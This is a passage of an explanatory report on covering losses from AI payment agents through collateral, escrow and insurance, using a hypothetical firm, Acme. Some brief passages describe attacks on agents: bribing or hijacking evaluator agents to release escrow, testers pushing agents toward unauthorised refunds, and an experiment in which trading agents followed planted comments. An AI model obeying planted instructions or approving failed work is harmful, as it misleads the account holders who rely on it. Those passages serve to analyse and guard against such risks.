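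Andy therefore has to sign before the money moves, either to pay the premium or to decline cover. Signing for each payment suits occasional transfers better than Acme's 4,000 payments a year, so Acme would need to buy cover in advance for a class of payments, such as those below $5,000 to established vendors.

### The formulas

Hua and colleagues tested the standard with a simple pricing model. Let M be the money at risk and p the true chance of failure. The underwriter can err in two ways: it takes a fraction fn of failing jobs for sound ones and a fraction fp of sound jobs for failing ones. Its estimate of the chance of failure is

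p̂ = p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp.

It then requires a share σ of the money as collateral:

σ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (p̂ − m))), and collateral = σ × M.

The midpoint m is the estimated chance of failure at which the provider must pledge half the money. The steepness s determines how sharply the requirement rises around that point. The premium covers the part that the collateral doesn't:

premium = p̂ × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ),

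where λ is the loading, an addition for the underwriter's costs, reserves and profit.

For a $1,000 job with an estimated 15% chance of failure, a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 10, the exponent is −10 × (0.15 − 0.20) = 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, σ is 1 ÷ 2.65, or about 0.378, and the provider pledges $378. The premium is 0.15 × 0.622 × $1,000, or about $93, and a 20% loading raises it to about $112. If the job fails, the account holder gets back $1,000, with $378 from the provider and $622 from the underwriter.

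The same settings give very different terms at other levels of risk.

| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral on $1,000 | Premium without loading |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $130 | $9 |
| 5% | $182 | $41 |
| 15% | $378 | $93 |
| 30% | $731 | $81 |
| 50% | $953 | $24 |

The premium falls at high risk because the provider then bears nearly all of the risk. At low risk, the provider must pledge $130 for a job with an average loss of only $10. Even a job with no risk would require $119 of collateral at this steepness. A steepness of 50 would reduce the collateral at 1% risk to a few cents, but would make the terms change abruptly near the midpoint.

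In the $1,000 example, the provider forfeits an average of $57 per job and the underwriter pays an average of $93. Together they pay $150, the same as the average loss without any cover. The provider will presumably try to recover its $57 through a higher fee. Unless someone behaves differently, the standard divides the average loss without reducing it. It does replace the account holder's 15% chance of losing $1,000 with a certain cost of $93, or $112 with loading. At larger amounts, this exchange could save a person or firm from ruin.

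### The simulation of 5,000 jobs

The simulation ran 5,000 jobs, with a median size of about $55 and an average failure rate of 15%. Each user estimated the chance of failure from a noisy sample of 100 past jobs and wanted cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers agreed to post very small amounts of collateral 90% of the time and the full value of a job 10% of the time. When a provider refused, the user went ahead without cover half the time and cancelled otherwise.

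With no loading and a perfectly informed underwriter, 44.6% of jobs were covered and users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. With a loading of 100%, 12.6% of jobs were covered and users' losses fell by 24%. The underwriter stayed solvent at every loading of 10% or more. Across all loadings, between 12% and 23% of failures were prevented.

Several features of the simulation make these results look better than they are. Users' losses don't include premiums, so in the $1,000 example a covered user appears to save the whole $150 average loss. After the $93 premium, the real saving is $57, the average amount the provider forfeits. With a loading of 100%, the premium rises to $187, so a user who judged the risk correctly would expect to be $37 worse off with cover. A very cautious user might still buy it, but users in the simulation's standard setting weigh only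 average losses, so those who buy at this price are mostly overestimating the risk.

Much of the reduction in failures also comes from cancelled jobs. In 100 jobs like the $1,000 example, the simulation's rules would lead providers to refuse collateral in about 40, and users would cancel about 20 of these. The cancellations would prevent 3 failures but also stop 17 jobs that would have succeeded. Users would cancel riskier jobs more often, about 12% of jobs with a 5% failure rate and 34% of those with a 30% rate. Still, cancelling one job in five at random would also prevent about 20% of failures.

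Hua and colleagues chose the failure rates for the experiment and didn't base them on real agents. Few firms would let an agent handle money if it failed 15% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.3%, which is Acme's best estimate, the formulas above would require $122 of collateral to cover an average loss of $3 on a $1,000 payment.

The underwriter's debt is weaker evidence than it seems. With perfect information and no loading, the premium on each job equals the average payout, so the underwriter's expected profit is zero. Given the sizes of the jobs, luck alone could easily move its final balance by about $1,500 in either direction. Hua and colleagues are right that an underwriter needs a loading, but the result mainly shows that a business with no average profit and no reserves can easily end up in debt.

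The results are more worrying when the underwriter underestimates risk. When it missed every failing job and raised no false alarms, cover looked cheap, 82% of jobs had it, and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the experiment, the largest reduction in the study, but only because a bankrupt underwriter can keep paying claims in the simulation. Real users would have gone unpaid, and the judgment-proof problem would have moved from the provider to the underwriter.

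The simulation also draws each failure independently, so it can't show what happens when many agents fail together. It doesn't test Shavell's reason for collateral either, which is that providers with money at stake have more reason to prevent failures. A simulated provider is exactly as likely to fail after pledging $378 as before, whereas a real one might pay for better tests. The simulation could therefore understate the benefit of collateral, and an experiment that let providers spend money on prevention would be more informative.

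### Who can afford collateral

The cost of collateral depends on how long it stays locked up. Suppose a provider serves 10,000 firms like Acme, each with an agent that pays out $25,000 a month, and must pledge 13% of the money at risk, as in the table's first row. If an evaluator judges each payment within a day, about $8.3 million is at risk at any time and the provider needs about $1.1 million in collateral. If customers have 45 days to discover a false invoice, $375 million is at risk and the provider needs about $49 million.

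A start-up might raise $1.1 million but probably not $49 million. It would prefer a short claims period. That would protect Acme against a transfer that visibly fails, but not against a fraud that takes a month to notice.

Large model developers could afford the longer period, but their customers have less need of collateral because they can sue the developer and collect, unless the contract caps the claim. Collateral matters most for smaller providers, which are least able to afford it. A strict requirement could push them out of the market, including some whose agents are safer than those of larger competitors.

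A construction contractor often can't set aside the full value of a building, so it buys a performance bond, which is another company's promise to compensate the client if the contractor fails to finish. A small provider could buy a similar bond for its agent. The company issuing the bond would have to judge how reliable the agent is, and Hua and colleagues regard this kind of judgement as the main obstacle to their standard, rather than the handling of escrow and claims.

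### Who judges a disputed outcome

Under the standard, the evaluator's decision determines who gets the fee, whether the provider loses its collateral and whether the account holder can make a successful claim. The decision is fairly easy for Andy's exchange because the bank's receipt shows the amount and the time. If the agreement also sets a minimum exchange rate, software can check that too.

Acme's payments are harder to judge. Suppose the agreement covers "incorrect payments" and the agent pays a false invoice from an approved vendor. Acme would call the payment incorrect, while the provider would say the agent did what Acme's rules allowed. An agreement that the agent will pay only bank accounts in Acme's vendor file would settle a dispute over changed bank details. No such test would settle whether a consultant's report was worth $4,900, and Acme's signed mandate can only help prove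 what Acme allowed.

Some escrow designs use another AI agent to judge the work. In Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, escrow holds the payment and the work until specialised evaluator agents decide whether the work meets the agreed terms. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, likewise gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. According to Mao and colleagues, its proposers pointed to more than $3 million of unaudited transactions between agents that had no escrow or verification. Evaluator agents make escrow possible for work that no simple rule can judge, but Mao and colleagues warn that they also give attackers a new target. Someone who takes control of the evaluator can release the money without attacking the agent that did the work.

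Instead of breaking in, a provider that is about to forfeit $378 could offer the evaluator's owner $100 to approve a failed job. If the owner earns $2 a job, the bribe is worth 50 jobs, so the owner would profit by accepting unless getting caught would lose it more business than that. The risk is greater if the provider chooses the evaluator, because providers may avoid evaluators that often rule against them. Even without a bribe, an evaluator that runs on the same model as the provider's agent could make the same mistakes, as the shopkeeping agent and its manager did at Anthropic.

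Letting either side appeal to a human arbitrator would limit the damage when the disputed sum justifies the fee. If an arbitrator charges $300 to read the evidence, nobody would appeal over Andy's $10, but a firm disputing a $50,000 payment would find the fee trivial. Hua and colleagues leave open which failures software should settle, which need a person and which should go to court.

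## Insurance for losses caused by AI agents

A provider that can't lock up $49 million of collateral could buy insurance instead, and so could Acme. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $500,000 in a year. About ten will lose that amount in a typical year, so an insurer could cover the losses by charging every firm $5,000, plus a share of its own costs. The firms still lose about $5 million in total, but no firm bears a $500,000 loss alone.

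An insurer only has to pay claims after a loss, but it can also act beforehand by refusing risky customers, charging them higher premiums, inspecting their systems or requiring precautions. Higher premiums and inspections can reduce total losses if they make customers more careful. Refusing to cover a firm protects the insurer, but the firm may keep using the same faulty agent without insurance.

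### What insurers sold in late 2026

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Under its aiSure product, an AI provider guarantees its customers a level of accuracy, and Munich Re reimburses the provider if the model falls short. The Royal Gazette reported that the Bermuda insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of this cover in partnership with Munich Re. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told the newspaper that each customer's target depends on the model and the guarantee. One guarantee for a card-fraud detection system was 99.9%, according to the podcast Data Science Conversations.

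Suppose Acme's provider guarantees that 99.5% of payments will be correct, and the agent gets 30 out of 4,000 wrong. Its accuracy is 99.25%, so the guarantee pays out. If the agent makes only one mistake, but on a payment large enough to ruin Acme, its accuracy is 99.975% and the guarantee pays nothing. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity events".

Armilla sells liability insurance that it designs and prices on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. Its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists coverage for claims by third parties over an agent's mistakes, including incorrect decisions and "failures to escalate". Coverage is limited to a total of $25 million per customer and $5 million per model. In one example, a procurement firm's agent falls below an accuracy target written into the policy and orders from the wrong suppliers, and the firm's clients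 then claim their extra costs. This is a double trigger, combining a missed target with a third-party claim.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with a safety standard, audits and liability cover (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). It offers coverage limits of up to $50 million and links its insurance to an audit against the standard, AIUC-1.

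Most insurance that might pay for an AI agent's mistakes comes from older policies that don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this "silent" cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Neither the insurer nor the policyholder can be sure what such a policy covers until someone makes a claim.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 53% were claims to cover the threat, 20% were exclusions and the rest were unclear. They worked mostly from marketing pages and public filings, and they describe their count of covered threats as an upper bound. A policy whose product page mentions "agent mistakes" may exclude many of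 them in its small print.

### The January 2026 exclusions

The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. Since January 2026, its optional forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which many businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage property. The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. Acme's agent fits that definition because it runs on a language model.

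The exclusion probably doesn't affect whether Acme can recover the $4,900 that its agent sent to a fraudster. General liability insurance seldom covers purely financial losses, so Acme would have had no claim before 2026 either. The exclusion matters more if the agent emails other companies to accuse an honest vendor of fraud and the vendor sues for defamation, which these policies often cover.

Some insurers have gone further than the standard forms. The American insurer W. R. Berkley filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. Leung and colleagues judged that it excludes 39 of their 55 threats, while the standard forms exclude 3. They warn, however, that a court could read the standard forms more broadly. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that American insurers have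 filed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that cyber policies assume an intruder, so an agent that deletes records with its own valid password may not trigger the policy. A loss from a payment the agent was allowed to make may not be covered for the same reason.

### Which of Acme's losses Armilla would cover

The table applies Armilla's published description to five failures. The wording of an actual policy could change any of the answers.

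| Failure | Would the policy pay? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends $4,900 to a fraudster | Probably not | Acme lost its own money, and the real vendor is only owed its unpaid bill |
| The agent renews $4,900 of software that nobody uses | Probably not | No outsider suffered a loss |
| The agent emails customers' bank details to the wrong supplier, and they sue | Probably | The policy covers accidental disclosure through a model's output |
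| Acme buys goods for a client, and the agent fails to escalate a doubtful order | Probably, if the agent also missed any accuracy target in the policy | The client claims its extra costs from Acme |
| Acme sues the agent's provider over the $4,900, and the provider holds the policy | Perhaps | The contract may cap what the provider owes, and the claim may be too small to exceed the deductible |

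Acme's everyday losses are therefore mostly outside the policy, while its customers' and clients' losses may be inside it.

Acme has a better chance of recovering the payment to a fraudster under its crime insurance. Chubb lists crime policies among those that may cover losses when a criminal sends fraudulent instructions. But these policies are often written on the assumption that the criminal deceived an employee. In 2024, fraudsters used a deepfake of the chief financial officer to obtain $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. The law firm Ropes & Gray places losses of this kind where crime, cyber and social-engineering cover meet. If the fraudsters had deceived an AI agent instead, the insurer could also have disputed whether anyone covered by the policy was deceived. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) reports that a commercial property firm tried to insure its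 agent as a regular employee but had to take a special policy instead. Acme should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the crime policy treats the agent's payments like an employee's.

Even when a loss should be covered, the parties may disagree about whose insurance should pay. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a customer that blames the agent's developer, while the developer says the customer gave the agent too much access. Acme's record of the agent's limits on the day of the loss would help settle the dispute.

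### What an AIUC-1 certificate tests

AIUC-1 is a list of requirements for agents, which AIUC revises every quarter. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements. Several would apply to a payment agent:

- Requirement D003 restricts the tools that an agent can use. Its controls include transaction limits and records of every tool call. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control.
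- Under D004, outside experts must test at least every three months whether the agent can take unauthorised actions or make decisions beyond its intended scope.
- Under E015, the company must keep logs that support an investigation.

In an example from AIUC, a tester tries to make an agent issue an unauthorised refund. The report records whether the limits stopped the refund, what the company fixed and whether a second test succeeded.

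A certified agent could still pay Acme's false invoice. The vendor's name was on the approved list and $4,900 was below the limit, so the payment was authorised. A tester looking for unauthorised actions might never try a changed bank account. AIUC-1 also requires outside tests of any other high-risk outputs on the provider's own list of risks, so Acme should ask whether that list includes false invoices.

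The number of tests also limits what a certificate proves. The voice-software company ElevenLabs reported 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even if an agent passed all 417 tests in a category and the tests were independent, the rule of three would show only that it fails less than about 0.7% of the time. That bound is loose for an agent that makes 4,000 payments a year, although passing tests designed to break it is stronger evidence than handling 417 routine invoices.

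AIUC has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited outside firms audit the controls. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008, when the banks that created mortgage securities also paid for their ratings. AIUC has some reason to be strict, because insurers will stop backing its policies if certified agents cause too many claims. But Leung and colleagues class AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that sells policies while other insurers pay the claims. Unless its commission depends on those claims, AIUC loses less from a lenient certificate than the insurers do. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in audits and warns that relying on a few assessors could create false confidence across the market.

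### Setting a premium without past claims

Insurers normally base premiums on past claims. There are few for AI agents, and those few may concern models that nobody uses any more. Trout and colleagues propose starting from tests of the agent itself:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance that a single use fails, and exposure is the number of uses. The adjustments reflect the agent's design, its industry, and the risk that many customers will claim at once.

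Suppose tests suggest that Acme's agent gets 0.3% of its 4,000 yearly payments wrong, at an average cost of $1,000. The expected loss is $12,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 because the agent has good safeguards, by 1.5 because it handles money, and by 1.25 because other customers use the same model. The result is $18,000, and a 10% profit margin raises the premium to $20,000.

An insurer can estimate the severity of losses from older claims, since a misdirected payment costs the same whether a clerk or an agent sent it. It can also hire testers to attack the agent and see how much they can make it pay. It could measure exposure from the model provider's usage records, much as some car insurers track how far their customers drive.

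The probability of a loss is harder to estimate. A run of 1,000 clean test payments is consistent with an error rate of 0.3% or 0.03%, and the premium would be $20,000 at the first rate and $2,000 at the second. If the insurer charges everyone $20,000, firms that know their agents are reliable will decline, and the insurer will be left with the riskiest customers. If it charges $2,000 and the higher rate is correct, it will lose money on almost every customer, like the underwriter that missed failing jobs in Hua and colleagues' simulation.

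An adjustment that gives a discount for safeguards could count them twice, because tests of the complete agent already reflect them. The formula also has no separate term for the insurer's running costs, which can be high if engineers have to examine every agent.

Tests are least useful for estimating ruinous losses. Suppose the agent could also cause a $2 million lawsuit. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year would add $2,000 to the expected annual loss, while a 1-in-100 chance would add $20,000, more than all the ordinary errors together. No affordable series of tests would show which probability is right.

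Insurers have sometimes estimated risks well with little data. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a retrospective study that found the insurers' figure to be of the right order of magnitude. But those insurers employed engineers who inspected each site, and reactor designs change less often than AI agents, which can change every few months.

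### Deductibles and moral hazard

Suppose Acme has found a policy that covers its expected losses of $12,000 a year, which consist of ten errors of $400 and two of $4,000. With a deductible of $1,000, Acme pays the first $1,000 of each loss. The insurer pays nothing for the small errors and $3,000 for each large one, so Acme still bears $6,000 a year. If the insurer applies the same formula to the $6,000 it covers, the premium falls to $10,000.

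A deductible spares the insurer the work of handling $400 claims. It also limits moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. Without insurance, Acme would buy a $1,500 bank-account check that prevented one of the $4,000 errors each year. With full insurance, the check would save Acme nothing. With the $1,000 deductible, it would save Acme $1,000, which is still less than the check costs.

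The insurer would save $3,000 from the same check, so it could offer Acme a $1,000 discount for installing it and both would gain. It could instead make the check a condition of cover. Either approach works only if the insurer knows about the check and can tell whether Acme keeps using it.

To avoid ruin, Acme needs a high limit more than a low deductible. With $500,000 in reserves, it can absorb $12,000 of errors in a year, and insuring them would cost more than the errors do on average. It could choose a $50,000 deductible and spend the savings on a higher limit. Since the agent can't pay out more than $25,000 a month by itself, this policy would mainly cover losses from lawsuits, long contracts and large payments that Jane approved.

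### The eight-part proposal

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes eight components for a working insurance market. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists the paper among its publications.

| Component | What it would mean for Acme's agent |
|---|---|
| Incident data | Insurers pool reports of wrong payments and near misses |
| Catastrophe modelling | They estimate how many customers a single fault could affect |
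| Standards | Auditors compare the agent with published requirements |
| Contract design | The policy states which of the agent's mistakes it covers |
| Risk selection | The insurer tests the agent before offering cover |
| Pricing | The premium depends on the tests and the number of payments |
| Monitoring | The insurer learns when the model changes or someone turns off a safeguard |
| Incident response and claims | Specialists stop the agent, find the cause and settle the claim |

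The components depend on each other. For example, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, such as hallucinations, because the same fault could affect thousands of customers. If "vendor verified" was based on a bank check that the model hallucinated, the insurer could use this exclusion to reject Acme's claim. The exclusion wouldn't apply if the error instead came from an out-of-date vendor file that the provider had connected to the agent.

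An investigator would need detailed logs to tell these causes apart. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompt on the bare model, which works only if the provider still offers that version. The exclusion could also remove coverage for much of what Acme wants to insure, since a language model's mistakes are the main new risk of using an agent. Acme should therefore compare a policy's exclusions with the causes of its agent's past errors before buying it.

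An insurer can also refuse a claim if the policyholder hasn't met the policy's conditions. Under the proposal, a lapsed certificate could be grounds for refusal. If Acme's policy required human review above $5,000 and Acme raised the threshold to $10,000 without telling the insurer, Acme might not be covered for the larger payments.

Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they build these components together, which is ambitious compared with today's $50 million. The lead author works for AIUC and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, all of which would gain from a larger market. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the main obstacle is that an insurer with good data can profit from keeping it secret. They argue that data on agents will be worth less because it goes out of date within months.

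### Evidence that insurers prevent losses

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argued that insurance can reduce moral hazard instead of causing it. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to look for cheap ways to prevent them. It handles claims from many customers, so it may learn things that no single customer could, and it can pass them on through prices, conditions and advice. Ben-Shahar and Logue thought insurers could sometimes do this better than government regulators.

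Steam boilers are the classic example of using insurance to prevent accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined insurance with regular inspections by engineers. An inspector could see corrosion and demand a repair before renewing the policy. Boiler explosions became much rarer, but over the same decades steel improved and states passed safety laws. Careful owners may also have been more likely to buy insurance. Insurance with inspections therefore plausibly reduced explosions, but this history doesn't show by how much.

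Insuring an AI agent is like insuring a boiler if the insurer can see the fault and the system stays the same between inspections. An insurer can see that a bank-account check is missing, but the system often doesn't stay the same, because a provider can replace the model the day after a quarterly test. AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after any material change, including a new model or a higher transaction limit, which would make the agent more like a boiler in this respect.

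American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that might cause fires. Trout and colleagues give a modern example, a circuit breaker that detects dangerous sparks. Underwriters Laboratories introduced a standard for these breakers in 1996, and the national electrical code required the breakers from 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that they could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

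The breaker may explain only part of that fall, because the requirement applied mainly to new homes and other kinds of home fires were also declining. Underwriters Laboratories no longer depended on insurers' money by then, so the example is better evidence for product testing than for insurance. Testing suits agents to the extent that thousands of firms use the same product, because one laboratory can find a fault for all of them. But unlike a circuit breaker, an agent faces deliberate attacks, such as a criminal rewriting an invoice until the agent accepts it.

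Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose sharply in the 1970s. In the 1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect insurers' closed claims and look for recurring causes. Doctors who adopted the practices this research led to got premium reductions of 15% to 25%. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%.

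Other research casts doubt on the size of the improvement. In 2002, the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse estimated about one anaesthesia-related death per 13,000 procedures in two hospital networks, which would mean that mortality had hardly changed. A randomised trial of 20,802 patients, published in 1993, tested the monitoring of patients' blood oxygen, which the claims research encouraged. Staff with the monitors detected low oxygen far more often, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications. The trial was too small to rule out a reduction in very rare deaths.

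Claims research could still work for payment agents because their tool calls leave a more exact record than most operations do. A lesson such as "compare the bank account with the vendor file" would also remain useful when the model changed, unlike advice about how to word a prompt for one model.

### Evidence that they don't, or that insurance adds risk

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied to the optimists in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argued that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to make their customers safer. Competition is a large part of the problem. Suppose research costing $1 million would reduce the whole industry's claims by $5 million. An insurer with 10% of the market would save only $500,000, so it wouldn't fund the research by itself. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may also lose customers to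 one that doesn't.

Trout and colleagues accept much of this, so they want insurers to share the cost of data and research. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide information that might have led to lawsuits. Doing so would reduce the insurer's own claims but leave everyone else less able to prevent future accidents.

Car insurance provides some of the best measurements of moral hazard. Sarit Weisburd (2015) studied customers of an Israeli insurer, some of whom had extra cover because their employers provided it. This helps separate moral hazard from the tendency of people who expect to crash to choose more insurance. She found that a $100 reduction in what a driver had to pay after an accident raised the chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault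 laws, which reduced drivers' liability for accidents, increased traffic deaths by about 6%. But Jaap Abbring and colleagues (2003) found no evidence of moral hazard in French insurance data, so the effect seems to depend on the contract and the drivers.

Moral hazard could be stronger with insurance for AI agents than with car insurance. A fully insured driver still wants to avoid injury, but a fully insured Acme would lose little if its agent paid a false invoice. The agent may not know about the policy, but the people responsible for it do, and they may supervise it less carefully. Jane might approve requests faster, or the provider might postpone a repair.

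Bank deposits are a closer parallel for account holders, who rely on a provider they can't easily inspect. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski compared state-chartered banks, whose deposits some American states insured in the early twentieth century, with uninsured national banks in the same states. The insured banks attracted more deposits and took more risk, because depositors no longer had a reason to avoid weak banks. Similarly, a firm that knows an agent's losses are insured may not ask how well the provider tests the agent.

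A study of banks in 96 countries by Deniz Anginer and colleagues (2014) found that generous deposit insurance was associated with riskier banks before the 2008 financial crisis but safer ones during it, probably because depositors had less reason to panic. Insurance for AI agents would share the drawback of greater risk-taking more than the benefit of preventing panic, because a provider doesn't usually become insolvent when its account holders all leave together, unless it also holds their money.

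### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest analogue to agent insurance because both cover fast-changing software that criminals attack. Trout and colleagues argue that careful cyber insurers reduce losses, based mainly on insurers' loss ratios (claims divided by premiums). Among large American cyber insurers, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread.

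This comparison proves little about prevention. The researchers sorted insurers by loss ratio and then compared those same ratios, so they would have found some gap even if the insurers differed only by luck. An insurer can also lower its ratio by raising premiums or rejecting risky firms, neither of which prevents an attack. The researchers also cite a more relevant German survey, in which losses to insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But firms that buy cyber insurance may have had better security to begin with.

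A 2021 report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than its supporters had hoped. In the Netherlands, Tom Meurs and colleagues (2023) analysed 481 ransomware attacks and found that, among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much as those without. Criminals who find a victim's policy have good reason to demand more, but insured victims may also have had more to lose, so the data can't show that insurance caused all of the difference.

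Acme's hard limits would reduce this danger. A fraudster who knows that Acme is insured still can't get more than $25,000 a month from the agent acting alone, whereas a ransom has no fixed maximum. Insurers could therefore reasonably require such limits, as many cyber insurers came to require a second proof of identity at login.

### The missing claims data

No insurer appears to have published data on claims involving AI agents. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, treats the lack of data on the frequency and size of losses as the first problem to solve. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give a cost in dollars.

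AIUC used public sources to build indices of AI incidents and AI use. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index roughly doubled each year, while the use index grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The indices mix many kinds of AI and many kinds of harm, and Trout and colleagues think the data are too noisy for firm conclusions. They also see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive.

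An insurer could test directly whether a safeguard prevents wrong payments. Suppose it covers 200 firms like Acme and requires a randomly chosen half to install a bank-account check. At an error rate of 0.3%, the 100 firms without the check would make about 1,200 wrong payments in a year. If the check prevented a quarter of such errors, the firms with it would make about 900, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer would learn almost nothing about catastrophic losses from this trial. If each firm had a one-in-1,000 chance of such a loss each year, the insurer would expect to see only one among all 200 firms every five years.

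## Losses that strike many agents at once

A common-cause loss hits many agents together because they share a model, a tool or a data source. An insurer might cover 200 firms that together average one ruinous loss every five years. If the firms' agents fail separately, the insurer pays a claim every few years. If all 200 agents run on one model and only a flaw in that model can ruin the firms, the same average may mean no claims for centuries and then 200 in a day.

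Controls on each agent do not necessarily limit the total loss across all agents. Suppose 10,000 firms take their lists of approved vendors from the same database. A criminal adds a false vendor to it and sends each firm an invoice for $4,900. Every agent finds the vendor on the list and pays, so the criminal collects $49 million. No payment reaches a $5,000 review threshold, no firm comes near its monthly cap, and every log correctly records that the agent checked the list.

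### Ten thousand policies

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a full claim for $100,000. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims. Even a very bad year, three standard deviations above the average, costs only about $13 million.

If a single shared fault triggers every claim, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining one.

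| Source of the claims | Average cost per year | Typical year | Very bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | $10 million | $10 million | $13 million |
| Nine-tenths independent errors, one-tenth a shared fault | $10 million | $9 million | $1 billion, one year in 1,000 |
| A shared fault | $10 million | Nothing | $1 billion, one year in 100 |

A premium of $1,200 per policy would bring in $12 million a year. If claims were independent, the insurer could cover a very bad year from modest reserves. To cover a shared fault, it would need to save $1 billion, which would take 83 years even if it had no other costs, and there is a 57% chance that the fault would occur before then.

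To be able to pay from the start, the insurer would need about $1 billion from investors. If the investors wanted an extra 8% a year for the risk, that return would cost $80 million a year, or $8,000 per policy, to cover an average loss of $1,000.

The mixed case is the easiest to misjudge because the insurer would see about $9 million of claims each year, and those claims would not reveal the fault that could bankrupt it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) warns that broad promises of compensation can fail when many customers need the money at once.

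### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Many agents already depend on the same providers, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounting for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Firms that choose different models may still get the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would presumably also agree more often than chance. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

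The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each chose a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% would have got none. Similarly, a false invoice could fool most firms' agents or hardly any of them.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured what this does to a group of traders. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that the gap between the share's price and its true value explained. If the remaining part has variance σ² for each agent and an average correlation of ρ between agents, then for N agents

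variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ².

Only the first term shrinks as agents join. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. Eight agents would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and adding more could not reduce it below 0.010.

More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Kim and colleagues, who studied far more models, did find that a shared provider slightly increased agreement on errors.

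### Herding without copying

Experiments on herding seem to have mixed results. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents copied one another less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. They also describe a simulation of up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimism spread and produced bubbles. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that models' trading strategies varied less than people's, but the models did not reliably produce the large bubbles that human traders do.

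These findings are compatible because agents can act alike without copying one another. If they receive the same information and interpret it the same way, they can all sell at once even though each relies on its own judgement.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the share's true value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up only of these agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how far the agents followed planted instructions, though an account holder's loss would be the same either way.

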